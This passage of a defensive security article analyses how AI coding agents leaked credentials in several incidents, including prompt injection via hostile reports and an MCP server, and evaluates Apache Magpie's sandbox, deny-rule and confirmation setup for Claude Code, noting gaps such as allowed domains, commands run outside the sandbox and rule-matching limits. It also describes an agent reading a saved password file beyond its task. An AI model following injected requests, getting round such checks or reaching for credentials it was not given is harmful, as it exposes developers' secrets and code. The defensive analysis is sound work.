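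**Nx s1ngularity.** A sandbox that hid the home directory would have left the install script little to find beyond the project's own files. Any agent the script started would have had the same limits. The limit on files matters most because the stolen data went to GitHub, which many developers allow network access to. Claude Code's default sandbox settings probably wouldn't have been enough, since they let commands read credential files. And if the developer had run the install command in an ordinary terminal, the agent's sandbox wouldn't have applied.

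Deny rules don't affect a script that opens files itself. At most they might have limited the agent that the script started, though JFrog says the flag the attackers used bypasses the agents' built-in protections. A clean environment and a vault launcher would have removed some of the secrets, but SSH keys and saved logins would have stayed on disk.

**The November leak.** An agent can't collect a password that isn't in its environment. A rule could block the most common command for listing variables, but an agent trying to solve a problem may well use one of the many other ways to list them. A limit on network traffic wouldn't have kept the passwords from the model provider.

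If, however, the passwords were in configuration files, as the headline about ten sessions suggests, a clean environment would have made no difference. A deny rule on those files would have blocked the assistant's usual ways of reading them, and a launcher would have let the files contain references instead of passwords.

In the 0DIN demonstration, a sandbox with a strict list of allowed domains should have blocked both the lookup and the connection to the attacker. The developer would also need to prevent the agent from retrying failed commands outside the sandbox, because this attack works by giving the agent an error to fix. If a clean environment had been the only defense, the attacker would have found no exported keys but could still have searched the developer's files. The agent's rules could have checked only the text of an ordinary setup command.

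**The GitHub MCP incident.** The sandbox doesn't cover MCP servers, and even if it did, the developer would have had to allow GitHub. A token limited to the public repository would have kept the agent out of the private ones. *AI Insider Threat* (McDaniel, 2026) cautions that a limited identity covers only part of what an agent can do if it can find other keys in .env files, logs or command-line sessions. So the narrow token would have to be the only GitHub credential the agent could reach.

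In the Comment and Control incident, removing the secrets from the agents' environment would probably have prevented the leak. A network limit would have done little to stop it, because the agents sent the secrets out through the code host they were working on.

### Apache Magpie's four layers

Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* explains how four credential protections fit together in one Claude Code configuration, whereas most advice covers one protection at a time. The project publishes this configuration and uses it itself. Its agents handle security reports before the details become public, so they regularly read text from strangers alongside confidential material.

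| Layer | How it works | What it is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Clean environment | A wrapper starts Claude Code without the shell's credentials | Subprocesses inheriting exported keys and tokens |
| Filesystem sandbox | The operating system restricts shell commands | Commands reading files outside the project |
| Tool permissions | Deny rules | Claude's own tools opening credential files, and the usual forms of commands such as cloud clients |
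| Forced confirmation | Ask rules | Actions that other people can see, such as pushing code, without the developer's approval |

The setup has no layer for vault launchers. It is a documented configuration, not a study, and Apache Magpie gives no figures on how many leaks the setup has prevented.

The threat model covers three kinds of failure. An agent asked to set up GitHub access might read a saved password file to spare the developer a step. A hostile report might contain a request for the contents of the Amazon credentials file "for context". And a subprocess might use a key inherited from the developer's shell, even though the agent never looked at the key.

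Apache Magpie excludes several threats that it can't stop this way. One is an attacker who already knows that the project folder contains a secret and writes a prompt injection to get it. The others include malicious MCP servers the developer has installed for all projects, and traffic that reaches a forbidden server through an allowed one.

### Why the setup needs both deny rules and a sandbox

Apache Magpie uses deny rules for Claude's built-in file tools, which run outside the sandbox. It uses the sandbox for scripts and other programs that the shell starts.

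Claude Code now applies Read deny rules to sandboxed commands too, but Apache Magpie's sandbox settings still add protection by blocking the whole home directory and then permitting selected paths. Shell commands therefore can't read a forgotten copy of a key elsewhere in the home directory, even if nobody has written a rule for it.

Apache Magpie also says the sandbox restricts an MCP server's subprocesses. But Anthropic states that local MCP servers run outside the sandbox, so developers shouldn't rely on it to restrict them.

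One layer can also limit the side effects of another. On Linux, a file that the sandbox hides looks missing to the agent, much like the configuration file in TechRadar's story, and the agent may start searching elsewhere. If the developer started the agent in a clean environment, it should find little in the environment variables.

### How gh keeps its token

A deny rule keeps Claude's Read tool out of the folder where gh, GitHub's command-line tool, stores its token, and the sandbox hides the folder from shell commands. But gh still works because the settings exclude it from the sandbox.

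Apache Magpie concludes that neither the agent nor a sandboxed command can ever read the token file. This is right about direct reads, but the agent can still use the token through gh. The network limit wouldn't prevent this even if it applied to gh, because the list of allowed domains includes GitHub's API.

The setup therefore relies on the developer to approve each change. After an audit in May 2026, Apache Magpie added confirmation prompts for several gh commands, including those that create repositories, publish snippets or manage SSH keys. Apache Magpie acknowledges that these prompts catch only the common form of each command and wouldn't stop a determined attacker.

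This leaves the setup exposed to a failure like the GitHub MCP incident. If gh has a token for every repository the developer can reach, a hijacked agent may be able to read private code without triggering an approval prompt, and it needs only one careless approval to publish that code. It would be worth limiting the token to the project's own repository. Masking the token might also let some developers run gh inside the sandbox.

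### Where the account of command matching differs from Anthropic's

Apache Magpie calls its deny rules for shell commands "advisory". One reason it gives is that Claude Code compares a rule only with the first command in a chain. A forbidden download command would then run if it followed a harmless one.

Anthropic's current documentation contradicts this, stating that Claude Code checks each part of a chained command. Apache Magpie's warning that wrappers can hide a forbidden program is also partly out of date, because deny rules now recognise several wrappers.

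Apache Magpie may be describing an older version of Claude Code, although its text can't be older than the May 2026 audit it mentions. Developers can check their own version by denying a harmless command and asking the agent to run it as the second command in a chain. Apache Magpie's advice to run commands one at a time does no harm, but if Anthropic's description is correct, the rules should match without it.

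The disagreement doesn't affect the main conclusion, since Anthropic doesn't regard command rules as a security boundary either. Apache Magpie relies on the sandbox's list of allowed domains to control where data can go, and uses the command rules only to catch careless attempts.

### How developers check that it works

A setup with four layers can fail without anyone noticing, for example if the sandbox is off or a path in a rule is wrong. Apache Magpie provides a verification skill that has the agent try forbidden actions, one command at a time, to confirm that Claude Code refuses them. This is more convincing than reading the settings file because it tests what the installed version does.

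Apache Magpie pins the versions of bubblewrap and socat, which the sandbox needs on Linux. It lets Claude Code update to the latest release and checks only that the version isn't too old. This gets security fixes to developers quickly, but the rules' behaviour can change between checks, as it did in Freitag's tests, so developers should rerun the verification after each update.

While the agent works, a status line always shows whether the sandbox is on. If Claude asks to run a command outside it, a hook adds a prominent banner to the permission prompt. Apache Magpie argues that a command could leave the sandbox unnoticed only if a developer overlooked both signals and approved the prompt.

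That is probably an improvement on a plain prompt, at least while the banner is rare enough to attract attention. But the hook responds only when Claude asks to turn off the sandbox for a particular command, and apparently not when it runs gh or the other programs that the settings always run outside the sandbox.

### The risks Apache Magpie accepts

One remaining risk is that a report, a comment or a project file may contain a password, which the Read tool will bring into the model's context. A deny rule can cover a file with a known name, but not a password in a bug report that the agent has to read. Apache Magpie's remedy is a policy of never committing secrets to the repository, which depends on people following it.

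MCP servers that a developer has installed for all projects are another accepted risk, because they bring their own tokens and tools into every session. Apache Magpie recommends reviewing them every three months and removing any that aren't in active use. That seems infrequent for a machine with access to unpublished vulnerabilities, especially since an update can make a server malicious.

The network limit also has gaps. The allowed domains include github.com and Google's API addresses, which attackers can use too. On macOS, the project turns on a setting that weakens network isolation so that certain tools can verify certificates.

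For machines where this matters, Apache Magpie suggests a packet filter, which makes the operating system block outgoing connections to any server that isn't on the list. Unlike the sandbox's proxy, the filter also covers gh and other programs that run outside the sandbox. It would still have to allow traffic to GitHub, where the Nx attackers sent the credentials they stole.
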